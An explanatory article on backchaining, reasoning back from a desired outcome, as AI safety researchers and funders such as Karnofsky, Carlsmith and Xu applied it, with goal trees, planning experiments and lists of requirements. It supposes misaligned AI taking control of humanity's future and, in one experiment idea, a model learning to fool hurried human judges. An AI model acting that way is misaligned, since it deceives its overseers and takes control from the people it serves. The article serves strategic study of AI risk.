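# Working backwards from a safe AI transition to a list of requirements

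## What working backwards means, and why people tried it on AI

Backchaining is reasoning from a desired outcome back through what must come before it, until the steps are ones someone could take now. Forward chaining starts from the present situation and the actions available, and works out what they would lead to. People commonly reason in both ways, and logicians and planners have studied them for decades. In the 2020s, some of the researchers and funders who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) began to use backchaining deliberately. They imagined the arrival of very powerful AI going well or badly, and listed what people would have to do or find out beforehand.

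### An everyday example

Suppose Ana wants to be at a friend's wedding in Lisbon on 20 June. Working backwards from the wedding, she needs a valid passport, a way of getting there and time off work. Her passport has expired, so she has to renew it, either by post, which takes six weeks, or at an urgent appointment, which costs more. To renew it by post, she has to send a form, a fee and a recent photograph by 9 May. She stops working backwards when she reaches something she can already do, which here is getting the photograph this afternoon.

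If she had chained forward, she would have started with what she has: a free afternoon, some savings and a laptop. She could compare fares or buy shoes. Both would be useful, but neither would remind her of the passport. Forward chaining turns up only feasible steps, because it starts from what she has, whereas backchaining can just as easily end at a step no one can take. Forward chaining also sometimes turns up a good thing nobody was looking for, such as a fare so cheap that she stays the week.

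Ana's reasoning can be written as a goal tree. The outcome goes at the top, and the things that would bring about each item go under it. Computer scientists call this an and-or tree because some branches are needed together and others are alternatives.

- Be at the wedding on 20 June (needs all three)
  - A valid passport (either will do)
    - Renewal by post (needs all: form, fee, photograph, envelope sent by 9 May)
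    - Urgent appointment (needs both: a free slot, the higher fee)
  - A way of getting there (either will do)
    - A flight (needs a seat she can afford)
    - A train (needs two extra days)
  - Time off work (either will do)
    - Her manager agrees to leave
    - A colleague swaps shifts

Adding an alternative to the tree raises Ana's chance of reaching Lisbon, and adding a condition lowers it. Suppose the post works nine times in ten and an urgent slot is free half the time. If those chances are independent, both routes fail one time in twenty, so the passport branch holds with probability 1 − (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.95. Ana needs all three conditions at the top, so their probabilities multiply. With 0.98 for travel and 0.9 for leave, she reaches Lisbon with probability 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.9, or about 0.84. The tree also shows that what is required depends on the route, since the 9 May deadline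 applies only if she relies on the post.

### Where the idea comes from

The logical version is as old as AI research. Newell and Simon (1956), in *The Logic Theory Machine*, described a program that searched for proofs in elementary logic. Stanford's library catalogue lists it as the first AI program to solve problems by heuristics, or rules of thumb. The program started from the theorem it had to prove. If the theorem was B and the program already had a proof that A implies B, it then tried to prove A. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, reported that it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, about half of them in under a minute each. They estimated that an exhaustive search, the main alternative they had devised, would have taken hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the program proved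 in minutes. Working backwards helped because the program could use the goal to rule out most attempts before making them.

It also led the program into dead ends. Given "p implies p" to prove, it found a perfectly valid step back to the bare statement "p", which is not a theorem, and had to try another route. (The 1958 vocabulary can mislead. Newell and colleagues used both "forward chaining" and "backward chaining" for methods that work back from the goal. In later usage forward chaining starts from what is given.)

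Planners took up working backwards separately. Robinson's *Energy backcasting* (1982) proposed setting the goals of energy policy first and then determining how to meet them. Robinson credited the physicist Amory Lovins, who had worked out "soft energy" paths in this way during the 1970s. Robinson's *Futures under glass* (1990) extended the method to environment and development problems over 20 to 100 years.

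Researchers who study public programmes usually call this method backward mapping. Elmore's *Backward mapping* (1979) applied it to research on how policies are carried out. Evaluators later built it into the "theory of change", a written account of how a programme should produce its results. Global Family Research Project's *An Introduction to Theory of Change* makes backward mapping the second of five steps, after choosing the long-term goal. The programme's own activities come third, so that a charity doesn't start from its existing work and reason towards a result that justifies it. According to the Wallace Foundation's *Theory of Change Tool for Strategic Planning*, the Aspen Institute's Roundtable on Community Change, which promoted the technique, wanted planners to define all the necessary and sufficient preconditions of the outcome. A list that meets this standard includes nothing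 dispensable and omits nothing needed. Ana's tree doesn't meet it, because it omits the precondition that the couple must still want to get married.

Working backwards is less reliable in a plan than in a proof, and this matters a good deal for AI. Each step in a proof is certain, because if A implies B and A is true, then B is true. The steps in an energy plan or a theory of change are judgements about cause and effect, so a planner can reason neatly back through five of them and still be wrong about the second.

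### How it differs from forecasting and scenario planning

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a probability attached. Ana might put the chance of an airline strike in June at 15 percent. Scenario planning tests a strategy against several plausible futures. Ana would check whether her plan still works if there is a strike, a backlog at the passport office, or both. For AI, a planner might pair each of three dates for the arrival of very powerful systems with each of three levels of difficulty in making them safe, and see how one policy fares in all nine cases. In a review of British energy scenarios, Mander and colleagues (2008) asked whether each scenario was a backcast or "prospective", their word for scenarios that look forward by extending a few key drivers.

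Working backwards doesn't require a probability estimate at the start, because planners choose an outcome, likely or not, and then identify what it depends on. The case for this method is strongest where people's choices can produce a future that present trends would not, and where forecasters have a poor record. AI arguably meets both conditions. Working backwards and forecasting still complement each other, because planners need probabilities to choose between branches of a goal tree, and they can use the tree to find out which forecasts are worth asking for.

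People confuse backchaining with forecasting because backchainers often write their reasoning as a story. *Have an Unreasonably Specific Story About The Future*, an essay for people who work on AI safety, recommends this but warns that the story will probably not come true. Each added detail makes a story less likely, even though vivid detail tends to make it feel more likely (psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy). The essay argues that a specific story is still useful because it gives critics something to attack, and because a person who cannot imagine even one route from their work to their goal has learned something important.

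### What the reasoning is about in AI

The terms "transformative AI" and "alignment" appear in nearly every AI list. Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A misaligned system pursues something else, and the fear behind most of the lists is that such a system could be capable enough to take control from people.

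Backchaining is attractive here because that fear is so far removed from everyday work. The same essay gives the example of a researcher who wants to make it cheaper to monitor AI systems for bad behaviour. The ultimate goal is to lower the chance that humanity wipes itself out with superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. One way to do that is to avoid building superintelligence unsafely, which is easier if people can get useful work out of weaker systems without those systems becoming dangerous. Monitoring lets people do this with more capable systems than they otherwise could. But it helps only if the leading AI companies adopt it, which they are more likely to do if it is cheap and they know about it. So the researcher should either work at such a company or publicise the results.

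Each link is open to question, and the assumption that companies heed outside research looks the weakest. As the essay acknowledges, backchaining of this kind checks that an action lies on a path to the goal but does not rank the paths. For example, one could use it to conclude that everybody should talk to friends and family about extinction risk, which may well help but is unlikely to be the best use of anyone's time.

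### Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy and the two stages

Holden Karnofsky's lists drew much of this thinking together. He co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and in 2022 was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker. According to GiveWell (2017), Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. In the announcement, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give over $4 billion across all causes and had begun funding AI safety in 2015. Karnofsky has since moved to the AI company Anthropic. In 2023 he disclosed that his wife, Anthropic's co-founder and president, owned significant equity in both Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI.

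Karnofsky's *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023) divides the problem into two stages. The first, the initial alignment problem, is to reach the point where very powerful systems, roughly at human level, exist and are safe. He is unsure how hard this is, and finds it plausible both that the problem barely exists at that level and that it is "fiendishly hard".

The second stage is the deployment problem, which is to reduce the risk that somebody may deploy dangerous systems even when somebody else knows how to build them safely. In *Racing through a minefield*, Karnofsky (2022) compared AI developers to racers crossing a minefield. A racer who goes too fast sets off a mine big enough to endanger everyone, and one who goes too slowly lets a less careful racer through. He thought the situation would be nerve-wracking even if safety added only about 10 percent to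 the effort of building a system, because so many developers might skip the extra work.

In a goal tree the two stages are joined by "and", because a safe first system helps little if a rival releases an unsafe one a year later. The stages are not independent, since Karnofsky hopes that the first aligned systems would do much of the work of the second stage, from further alignment research to better monitoring. The tree in *Have an Unreasonably Specific Story About The Future* has two "critical paths" at the top, joined by "or": raise the chance that people build superintelligence safely, or lower the chance that they build it unsafely. The two approaches are compatible, because Karnofsky describes what the whole world has to get through, while the essay offers a test for one person's work, which passes if it helps on either path.

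### The complaint behind the lists

Grantmakers particularly need steps of this kind. When Coefficient Giving funds work on lead poisoning, it can aim to reduce the amount of lead in people's blood and, in the meantime, track measures such as how much lead is in spices and paint. It has no comparable measures for goals like lowering the probability of global catastrophe, so it relies more on choosing and ranking intermediate goals, which someone first has to identify.

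Karnofsky's *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (2022) disputed a belief he saw as common among effective altruists, whose movement around evidence-based giving supplied much of the money for AI safety. They believed that the movement had plenty of thinkers but was short of money, power or connections. Karnofsky thought it was short of answers. Until research improved, he expected "relatively few tangible, well-targeted ways" to use money or influence to make transformative AI go well. He roughly estimated that fewer than 20 people were working full-time on such questions, not counting anyone working alone.

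One of his examples shows why the missing answers held up spending. If alignment is very hard, funders should put their money into persuading the world of this and getting developers to coordinate. If it is fairly easy, they might do better to help the most careful developers move faster. Either programme could use enormous sums, and a funder who guessed wrong could make matters worse. Karnofsky also believed funders would gladly put up a billion-dollar prize for progress on alignment if someone could specify what the prize was for. He published a list of research questions in response, and a "playbook" of measures the following year. His view of the shortage later changed a great deal. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he described a field full of concrete projects ready to start.

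One commenter on the 2022 post thought its questions couldn't be answered in the form it posed them. The commenter argued that asking how difficult alignment will be in general gets nowhere, and that one has to reason backwards from a particular failure. Starting from a future in which unaligned AI has killed everyone, one would ask what form the AI took, which of today's systems it descended from, and what engineers or organisations could have done to prevent it.

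## Where the reasoning starts: a good outcome, a waystation or a disaster to prevent

Two people who work backwards from different outcomes can produce lists with almost nothing in common. The commenter on Karnofsky's 2022 post wanted to start from a future in which AI had killed everyone, while one of Karnofsky's own questions starts from a future in which nearly everything has gone right. Others start from an intermediate situation that would make success easier to reach.

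### A realistic best case

Karnofsky asked what a "realistic best case transition to transformative AI" would look like. Answering means assuming great luck in two respects, each at about the 99th percentile of what might happen. First, researchers solve alignment thoroughly, so that making a system safe is straightforward and cheap. Second, the people at all the leading AI companies, and many senior advisers in the governments that matter, act in practice on what is best for the world. Karnofsky allowed that they might do so under pressure from employees, investors and the public. The task is then to describe, step by step, how the world gets from there to a great outcome.

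A world with both pieces of luck would come up only about once in 10,000 if the two were independent, but assuming it is useful because it removes the two problems that fill most other lists. Karnofsky found that many others remain. One is whether things would turn out well if companies sold aligned AI as an ordinary commercial service, and what regulation would help if not. Another is digital people, meaning minds that run on computers and have interests of their own. If anyone could create as many as they liked and each had a vote, whoever owned the most computers could win every election. A third is that if countries race to settle the galaxy, humanity won't get a "long reflection", a period in which it works out what it wants before doing anything irreversible. Preventing that race might take some kind of global governance, but Karnofsky didn't know what form it should take or how the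 world should get there.

Karnofsky thought that building an aligned AI and asking it what to do might work out perfectly well, but that nobody should count on it. He imagined that the first transformative AI is a mind upload, a working copy of a human mind in a computer. An upload of a kind and sensible person would count as aligned, since it would want what that person wants, and it could copy itself until the copies together were superintelligent. But even a million copies would not be an authority on how digital people should vote, so they could want a good outcome without knowing what it would look like. The example is less convincing if the copies can think fast enough to put centuries of study into the question. Karnofsky also pointed out that developers might, for safety, build narrower systems that are good at science but can't advise on such matters.

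He also wanted a "cooperation-compatible" answer, meaning one that rivals could share. A company should be able to publish its vision, and competitors who expect the company to follow it should become more willing to cooperate. His example of a vision that fails this test is a developer planning to impose a world government by force, trusting only its own judgement. Every rival who learns of the plan has a reason to get there first. Karnofsky believed the major AI companies wanted to do the right thing, but had little to say about what that was and assumed the worst of one another. He thought widespread agreement on a good vision would easily be worth billions of dollars to funders. In 2022 he guessed that fewer than ten people were focused on finding one.

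### Starting partway

It may not be possible to describe success completely. In a 2025 essay, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked with Karnofsky at Open Philanthropy, described an alternative: a waystation, which is a milestone short of an acceptable end state that people can plan towards now. He distinguishes two such end states. In "victory", people avoid losing control of AI and also get the main benefits of superintelligence. In "costly non-failure", they keep control but give up some of those benefits.

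One of his examples of a waystation is a global pause on the most advanced AI development. Another is a computer emulation of a human brain, which could do safety research at great speed and would start out with human motives. A third is an AI system well short of superintelligence that can do much of the alignment research itself. He also lists a way of formally verifying that a system is safe, a powerful coalition of actors who care about safety, and a standoff in which rivals hold each other back by threatening sabotage. A plan can use several waystations in sequence. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, propose a halt followed by work to enhance human researchers.

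Working backwards from a waystation is attractive because the chain of reasoning is shorter. If each link has an 80 percent chance of being right, a chain of six links from today to a flourishing world holds with probability 0.8⁶, or about 0.26, while a chain of two links to a waystation holds with probability 0.64. The other four links still have to be worked out, so starting partway helps only if people will be better placed to do that later, because they have more time, know more or have better help. A pause that people spent just waiting for it to end would not meet this condition. Carlsmith similarly writes that a good waystation makes it clear why the path becomes much easier from there.

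One reader of the essay suggested a related term, "endgame", for a state in which the existential risk from AI is negligible, either indefinitely or for long enough that humanity can plan its future carefully. A pause could be an endgame in one strategy and a waystation in another, so two groups campaigning for the same pause may need quite different lists of requirements.

Carlsmith also shows how an end state that sounds only slightly more ambitious can change the list of requirements. He wants to improve the odds of safety across the range of problems we might face. Someone who wanted safety however hard the problem turned out to be would have to plan for a world in which a sudden discovery lets anybody turn an old iPhone into a superintelligence able to take over the world. Working backwards from safety in that world, they could easily arrive at a highly coercive global government, which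 would bring other dangers.

### Starting from a disaster

Mark Xu argues for starting from danger in *Defusing AGI Danger* (2020). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.) Xu imagines someone who is next to a bomb about to explode and wants nobody to get hurt. Working backwards from that goal, or backchaining, they might decide to defuse the bomb. They would need to know about bombs to do that, so they should take a class, but there is no time. Xu argues that backchaining can fail in this way because it fixes a person's attention on one route when there are many.

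Now suppose the person asks why the explosion would hurt anyone. The timer will hit zero and activate a diode, current will flow from the battery into the explosive, and the blast will throw bits of metal at people standing nearby with nothing in the way. Each part of this explanation suggests a remedy, such as stopping the timer, breaking the circuit, putting up a barrier or telling everybody to move. In a goal tree, the disaster sits at the top with its conditions joined by "and", so removing any one of them prevents it, just as an expired passport is enough to keep Ana at home. Xu also thinks it is easier to be specific about something one expects to happen.

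Xu applied this to an argument by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo argued that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, that these AIs will pursue large-scale goals, that the goals will conflict with what people want, and that the AIs will therefore gain control of humanity's future. Xu saw little hope of stopping companies from building such systems or deploying them widely, because the economic incentives are so strong. So Xu broke down the part of the argument about goals, which gave six research questions. They include how to train systems that don't pursue goals, how to keep goals from growing in scope, and whether some simple goal, such as imitating a human, would be safe.

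All six questions are technical. None is about halting AI development, because Xu judged that attempts to prevent AGI were very unlikely to succeed. So even a list that starts from a disaster depends heavily on which steps toward that disaster its author thinks people can prevent.

Xu acknowledges that the method also requires the story to be complete and true. If AI is dangerous by default, in many ways that nobody has thought of, ruling out one story helps very little. Xu compares this to a programmer who has checked the first ten lines of a thousand-line program and found no bug. A story can also be persuasive but false. Someone who fears that a ghost in the machine will rewrite its own code might build excellent safeguards against self-modification that do nothing about the real danger.

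In the comments, a reader who leaned towards "disaster by default" suggested splitting one's effort between the two approaches according to how likely one thinks each kind of world is. Xu disagreed, comparing the choice to guessing random digits when 80 percent are ones and the rest are zeros. The best strategy is to guess "one" every time, which is right 80 percent of the time, whereas guessing "one" on 80 percent of occasions is right only 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The reader replied that research, unlike guessing, has diminishing returns. If the value of work grows with the logarithm of the hours spent, the best share of hours *h* to spend on the likelier world is the one that maximises 0.8 log *h* + 0.2 log(1 − *h*), which is *h* = 0.8. Xu accepted that diminishing returns and the value of learning from other projects could justify spreading the effort over time. The reader's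 argument seems stronger, since early work on a neglected question usually teaches more than the thousandth hour on a familiar one.

### Is one path to success enough?

Others in AI safety reply that a movement which thinks mainly about disasters will never get to the end of them. Their argument has three premises:

1. There are many ways for the transition to fail, and any one of them is enough to ruin it, so people have to avoid them all.
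2. There are many ways for it to succeed, and people need only one.
3. Failures are easier to describe and less controversial, so people drift towards working on them.

They conclude that people working on the problem should at least consider how they might succeed, since humanity is more likely to succeed by following a plan than by continually reacting to emergencies.

The third premise is plausible. People can easily justify research on monitoring AI systems by saying that someone might lose control of one, or work on computer security by saying that someone might steal one. Visions of a good future attract far more criticism because they contain claims about what is good for people.

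The contrast between the first two premises is weaker than it looks, because they describe the same event in opposite terms. A path succeeds only if it avoids every failure along the way. Suppose there are five independent ways to fail, each with a probability of 10 percent. The chance of success is then 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, even if someone describes the same future as "one path to success".

A plan is more likely to succeed when one step removes several failures at once. If a permanent halt to AI development removed four of the five, the chance would rise to 0.9, though the world would also give up most of what AI could offer. In Xu's terms, each danger story is a chain of conditions joined by "and", and the stories are joined by "or". To succeed, people have to prevent at least one condition in every story. They can save a lot of work by finding a condition that many stories share, which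 someone who looks at one disaster at a time could easily miss.

Karnofsky gave a reason to doubt the first premise as well. In *Success without dignity*, he argued that there is a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the research fields and communities focused on misaligned AI hardly grow. In his earlier success stories, a leading AI company and an organisation that sets and monitors standards make many good choices, but he did not think such stories were the only hope. If he is right, some failures may not happen even though nobody planned to prevent them, which also counts against the idea that success will probably come from somebody's plan.

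More practically, imagining success shows which problems would remain. If developers could align an AI to any values, which values should they choose? If researchers could read an AI's reasoning perfectly, would a world full of extremely capable artificial agents be safe for people? These questions resemble the ones Karnofsky reached by assuming extraordinary luck, and lists centred on alignment tend to miss them.

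### Goals, threats, developments and actions

One writer who works on AI risk combined the two starting points in a list with four layers. The writer used to describe the job by saying that there are a lot of ways AI can go wrong, but came to doubt that preventing bad things would lead to a world worth living in. The top layer is the goal that individuals and society can keep moving towards better versions of themselves. The second layer is the main threats to that goal, which are catastrophic terrorism, a small group of humans or AIs seizing power, and people gradually losing influence. The third is developments that would counter the threats, and the fourth is actions that would bring them about.

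The third layer was new. Its items have to be things that exist in the world, so "there is no misaligned superintelligence" doesn't qualify. The items are many AIs with different aims, so that none dominates, and AI that individuals control, that serves their interests and that leaves them able to make meaningful choices. Individual control matters because ordinary people's power now comes mainly from their ability to withhold their labour and to threaten to overthrow a system they dislike. AI could weaken the first by replacing workers and the second by replacing soldiers.

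These items created a problem, because if everyone controls a powerful AI, terrorists do too. Developers could train the AIs to refuse dangerous requests, but that is hard to combine with individual control. The writer therefore added to the list a society "hardened" against attack, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA so that nobody can buy the parts of a dangerous virus. This made the writer considerably more enthusiastic about "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that protect people. The change in priorities came from a conflict between two items on the list, which a separate list for each threat would not have revealed.

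This account is one person's experience, and the writer admits to tidying up the layers afterwards. The writer also isn't sure society can be hardened enough, since attackers may have the advantage in some fields. Having many AIs may not help much either if all of them are badly misaligned. The writer wonders whether a world with one AI making paperclips, another making pencils and a third making rubber ducks would be any better than a world with only the first.

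### One exercise from three starting points

The easiest way to see how the starting point affects the list is to work from three starting points in turn, stopping at three items for each.

For the goal of "no AI takeover", Carlsmith compares AI developers to explorers in a dark cave, parts of which are covered in slime that releases poison gas when touched. The explorers need a lamp that melts the slime (methods of making AI safe), a torch to see it by (ways of measuring the risk), and the restraint to stand still until the way is clear (the ability to hold development back).

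For "a pause the world can enforce", one can ask how a pause would collapse. A country might train a forbidden system in secret, or openly because nobody would punish it. Everyone might also give up because they could not agree on what they were waiting for. The two sources of power in the four-layer list suggest two of the items for "people keep meaningful control of their lives". The third comes from asking who would really be in charge if people made most of their decisions on an AI's advice.

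| No AI takeover | A pause the world can enforce | People keep meaningful control of their lives |
|---|---|---|
| Methods that stop an AI from acting against its developers, even if it wants to | Inspections that can find large stocks of AI chips and check their use | Income and bargaining power for people whose work AI can do |
| Tests that show a system is dangerous before anyone deploys it | Penalties that governments would really impose, even on a powerful country | Limits on any small group's command of automated police and soldiers |
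| A rule that makes every leading developer stop when a system fails the tests | Agreed conditions for ending the pause | AI advisers that serve the user's interests ahead of the seller's |

The lists for preventing a takeover and for enforcing a pause overlap, because a rule that makes developers stop is a small pause, and the conditions for ending a large one would probably include passing the tests. The third list has no items in common with the others, and a dictator with a perfectly obedient AI could satisfy every item in the left-hand column and none in the right-hand one.

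The right-hand column is also obviously incomplete. If AIs took over, people would lose control of their lives, so a complete list for that goal would include everything in the left-hand column. The omission happened because the exercise stopped at three items and others came to mind first. A broad goal implies more requirements than a narrow one, so it's easier to forget some.

The lists can also conflict. Inspectors who can find every large stock of chips, backed by governments that can punish anyone, would hold a great deal of concentrated power, so a person who started from individual control might oppose them. Two people could argue about chip inspections without noticing that they disagree about the end state.

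### Experiments on planning backwards

Psychologists have tested whether people plan better when they start from the end, though on much smaller problems. In *Backward planning*, Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016) reported four experiments on people's tendency to finish things later than they expect. They randomly assigned participants to plan from the goal back to the present, from the present forward, or with no set direction. In one experiment, 232 students imagined getting ready for an eight o'clock dinner date. The backward planners expected to be ready 31 minutes early, compared with 43 minutes for the forward planners and 45 for the rest. The same pattern appeared when 136 students planned an imaginary essay and when 147 planned a real project of their own.

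In the final experiment, 187 people recruited online planned a real project with a deadline in the next two weeks, and 125 of them later reported that they had finished it. This allowed the researchers to compare predictions with results:

| How they planned | Days to spare, predicted | Days to spare, actual |
|---|---|---|
| Backward | 2.82 | 2.64 |
| Forward | 3.91 | 1.98 |
| No instruction | 3.00 | 1.79 |

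The backward planners' predictions were nearly right on average, while the other participants' predictions were one to two days too optimistic. Backward planning made no statistically significant difference to when people finished. The comparison leaves out everyone who hadn't finished or didn't reply, so it probably understates how late people were. Backward planners had begun by thinking about the deadline, which may have moved their predictions closer to it. Wiese and colleagues doubted that this was the whole explanation but could not test it.

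For someone making a list of requirements, it matters more whether backward planners think of things that others miss, and the evidence that they do is thin. When planning the dinner date, they listed about 13 steps, compared with 11 or 12 in the other groups, and expected more obstacles. With real projects, they did not list significantly more steps or expect significantly more obstacles. The pooled results for all four experiments show a small increase in both, but the effect sizes printed for the last experiment are almost identical to those for the first, even though the two had different results. This looks like a copying error.

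Park, Lu and Hedgcock (2017), in *Relative Effects of Forward and Backward Planning on Goal Pursuit*, found that backward planners were more motivated, had higher expectations of success and felt less pressed for time. Iasevoli (2018), in *Teach Students to Plan in Reverse, Study Suggests*, describes two of the experiments. In one, 53 American undergraduates ordered 15 study activities for a real exam, and in the other, 60 students at a Chinese business school did the same for an imaginary job interview. In both, the backward planners said they would put in more effort. In a further experiment, backward planners also did better in a final exam, as Park reported in Quartz's *The order in which you plan makes a difference*. The advantage appeared only when the plan was complex, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Trying to Get Ahead?*.

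Making the world safe from AI differs from the students' planning in two ways, so its complexity may not favour working backwards. Many of these students received their activities ready-made and only had to sort them, whereas for AI the hard part is finding out what the activities are. A student also controls most of what goes into passing an exam. And working backwards takes more effort. Ünlü (2024), in *Goal Distance as Boundary Condition for Backward Planning*, asked 104 people to put 19 tasks in order for a company event. Those who worked backwards rated the job's difficulty at 4.8 on a seven-point scale, on average, compared with 3.4 for those who worked forwards.

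Boulton (2019), *Started from the future now we're here*, is probably the study closest to the AI case, because the goals were vague and personal. Students described the person they would ideally like to become, in either the near or the distant future, and then planned how to get there. Three experiments found some evidence that backward planning increased motivation for the near future, but none that it did for the distant future. Because the results were inconsistent, Boulton advised companies to be cautious about promoting such exercises.

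*Backward reasoning through AND/OR trees to solve problems* recommends searching back from a goal when the goal is known, as it was for Newell and Simon's theorem-proving program. When people have little idea where they want to end up, it can be more efficient to search forward until they find somewhere desirable. "No AI takeover" is much closer to a known goal than "a great outcome" is, which may be partly why so many people start from a disaster to prevent.

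## How stories about the future become a list

Ana could work back from the wedding to a list because she knows how passports and trains work, but nobody has experience running a company that is months away from transformative AI. People who want a list for that situation have mostly made up stories about it and looked for what the stories have in common.

### A company with three months to decide

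In an appendix to *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, Karnofsky posed a dilemma. The head of an AI company is more than 95 percent sure that scaling up one of its systems would produce a "virtual scientist", able to automate research and quickly develop extremely advanced technology. The work would take three months, at a price the company can afford. But the company isn't confident that it could align the resulting system, and would need at least another year to become confident. It also has little idea how close its rivals are. It could build the system and hope for the best. It could ask other companies to be careful too, but it would have to decide what to show them. Or it could go to the government, but it would have to work out whom to approach and what to ask for.

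Karnofsky suggested attacking such questions in three steps:

1. Write down a large number of plausible situations in which a company or government might find itself as transformative AI approaches.
2. Work out its best moves in each one.
3. Look for moves that recur, and ask what the company or government should do today so that it can make them later.

He had tried some of this himself and ended up with a simple flowchart that covered a fairly broad class of situations. Information security, which here means preventing the theft of a trained AI through a cyberattack, seemed to him extremely difficult and extremely important in a wide range of them.

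The appendix doesn't set out the situations he used, but a small invented example shows how security can emerge from such an exercise.

| Situation | What the company might do | What happens if someone steals the system |
|---|---|---|
| It needs another year to make the system safe and knows nothing about its rivals | Hold the system back and keep testing | The thief can run it tomorrow, untested |
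| It is two years ahead of everyone | Spend the lead on safety research | The lead disappears |
| It is level with two rivals and on good terms with them | Agree with both to wait | Someone who never agreed to wait has the system |
| Its government wants to take over the project | Hand over the system with limits on its use | The limits don't bind the thief |

All four plans in the middle column depend on the company being able to decide who runs the system, so security would appear as a condition under every branch of a goal tree. None of the plans mentions security, and someone who thought about only one of these situations would be unlikely to start with it.

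A fifth situation is an exception, because a theft changes very little if several rivals already have equally powerful systems or the company has published its own for anyone to download. The exercise therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that security matters wherever a plan involves holding a system back. The results also depend on who writes the situations, since a person who keeps imagining one careful company in the lead will conclude each time that it should guard its lead.

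Karnofsky expected the same exercise to turn up other things to do early, such as deciding when AI research is too dangerous to publish, or setting up ways for companies and governments to coordinate. He conceded that playing with "wacky hypothetical scenarios" does not have a great record as a way of learning about the world, and that the situation would become clearer as transformative AI got closer. But he thought even small gains would be extremely valuable. He knew of no plausible proposal for what a company should generally try to do if it found itself close to transformative AI.

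### The eleven questions

The dilemma falls under one of the eleven questions on Karnofsky's list. He divided them into three groups and described who was working on each question in early 2022.

| Group | Question | Who was working on it, as far as Karnofsky knew |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | How difficult will alignment be? | Fewer than 10 people |
| | What experimental results would tell us a lot about that? | Fewer than 10 |
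| | Which well-defined research is especially likely to help? | Fewer than 10, even part-time, were comparing research programmes |
| | What result would deserve a $1 billion prize? | Nobody, in the form he had in mind |
| Strategy | How should we value different long-run outcomes relative to each other? | Fewer than 10 doing directly relevant work in ethics, and nobody aiming straight at an answer |
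| | How should we value different medium-run outcomes? | Little outside Open Philanthropy |
| | What does a realistic best case look like? | Fewer than 10 |
| | What should a company or government do when it is close to transformative AI? | A handful at most |
| Speed and shape of change | What will the first hugely important uses of AI be? | Nobody |
| | Will the change be fast or slow? | One colleague at Open Philanthropy, and little else |
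| | How should funders change their investments? | Two finance professionals who were starting an advisory firm |

These are one well-connected person's impressions, and he said he could easily be missing people. The figures also can't be added together, because one researcher may count under several questions.

Answers to the alignment questions would mainly settle whether funders should back warning the world or speeding up the most careful developers. Karnofsky was bothered that he couldn't describe even an imaginary experiment that would convince him a system was safe. He proposed starting with a bad experiment and improving it. For example, researchers might train a model to give answers that hurried human judges rate as helpful, honest and harmless, and then see whether judges who take more time agree. If they do, that is some evidence that the model has learned to be honest and not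 just to fool people in a hurry. But a better liar would fool the patient judges too, so researchers would write down that flaw, design an experiment that avoids it, and repeat the process. Once optimists and pessimists both accepted an experiment, funders could pay for it or, if the necessary AI didn't exist yet, pay forecasters to predict the result.

The strategy questions matter for larger funding decisions. Karnofsky guessed that funders could usefully spend billions of dollars making some intermediate outcomes more likely, such as one country developing transformative AI before another, or everyone developing it five years later. But they would first need good reason to think the outcome was desirable. That depends partly on values, since someone who thinks only a nearly perfect future counts for much will accept different risks from someone who mostly wants to avoid extinction. Karnofsky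 hoped that people with different values could find a compromise valuation they would all gain from acting on.

The last group concerns how much warning people will get. In the fastest case Karnofsky described, an AI that improves itself goes within weeks from not very capable to able to take over the world. In the slowest, the world gets well over a decade of clear and widely accepted warning signs. A funder who expects the fast version should put money directly into alignment and into the culture of the few companies likely to lead. One who expects the slow version has time for broader work, such as improving institutions generally. Knowing AI's first important uses would also help people decide what to work on. If police forces and armies were going to rely on robots, for instance, people worried about coups could start learning about those industries now.

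The investment question belongs on the list because an extra percentage point of return each year on $10 billion comes to about $1 billion over ten years. Karnofsky also mentions "mission hedging", which means buying assets that will do well if transformative AI comes early, so that funders have the most money in the futures where they most need it.

### A question is not a condition

Every item on Karnofsky's list is a question, whereas working backwards is supposed to produce conditions. A condition is a state of the world that either holds or doesn't, such as "nobody outside the company can get at the system". Answering a question changes nothing until somebody acts on the answer. Having a valid passport, for example, is a condition of Ana getting to Lisbon. How long the post takes is a question that helps her choose between two ways of getting the passport. She could leave it unanswered,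 book an urgent appointment and still arrive on time.

The value of an answer therefore depends on the decision it informs. Suppose a funder has to choose between the two alignment programmes. The right choice does 10 units of good and the wrong one does 5 units of harm. A funder who thinks alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy can expect (0.5 × 10) − (0.5 × 5) = 2.5 units from either programme. A reliable answer would raise this to 10, so it is worth 7.5. A funder who is already 95 percent sure can expect 9.25 units without the answer, so it is worth only 0.75. If a third programme did 10 units of good however hard alignment was, the answer would be worth nothing to either funder.

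This is presumably why Karnofsky listed applications for every question. It also means that the eleven questions are not themselves requirements. The world could get through the transition without answering any of them, if people happened to choose well or found measures that help in every case. It could also fail after answering all eleven, because nobody acted on the answers.

Some items are hard to classify. A method for aligning AI is an answer to a research question, but once someone has found it, using it becomes a condition for many routes to success. The prize question turns a research question into a condition, because a funder offering $1 billion for a result has to describe it exactly enough for a judge to tell whether someone has achieved it.

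### Nearcasting

A drawback of making up many situations is that most will be set in a distant and unfamiliar world. Later in 2022 Karnofsky tried to avoid this with "nearcasting", his word for answering strategic questions on the assumption that transformative AI arrives soon, in a world much like today's. He adapted the word from "nowcasting", as in an election nowcast, which estimates who would win if people voted today. That is easier than predicting who will win on election day.

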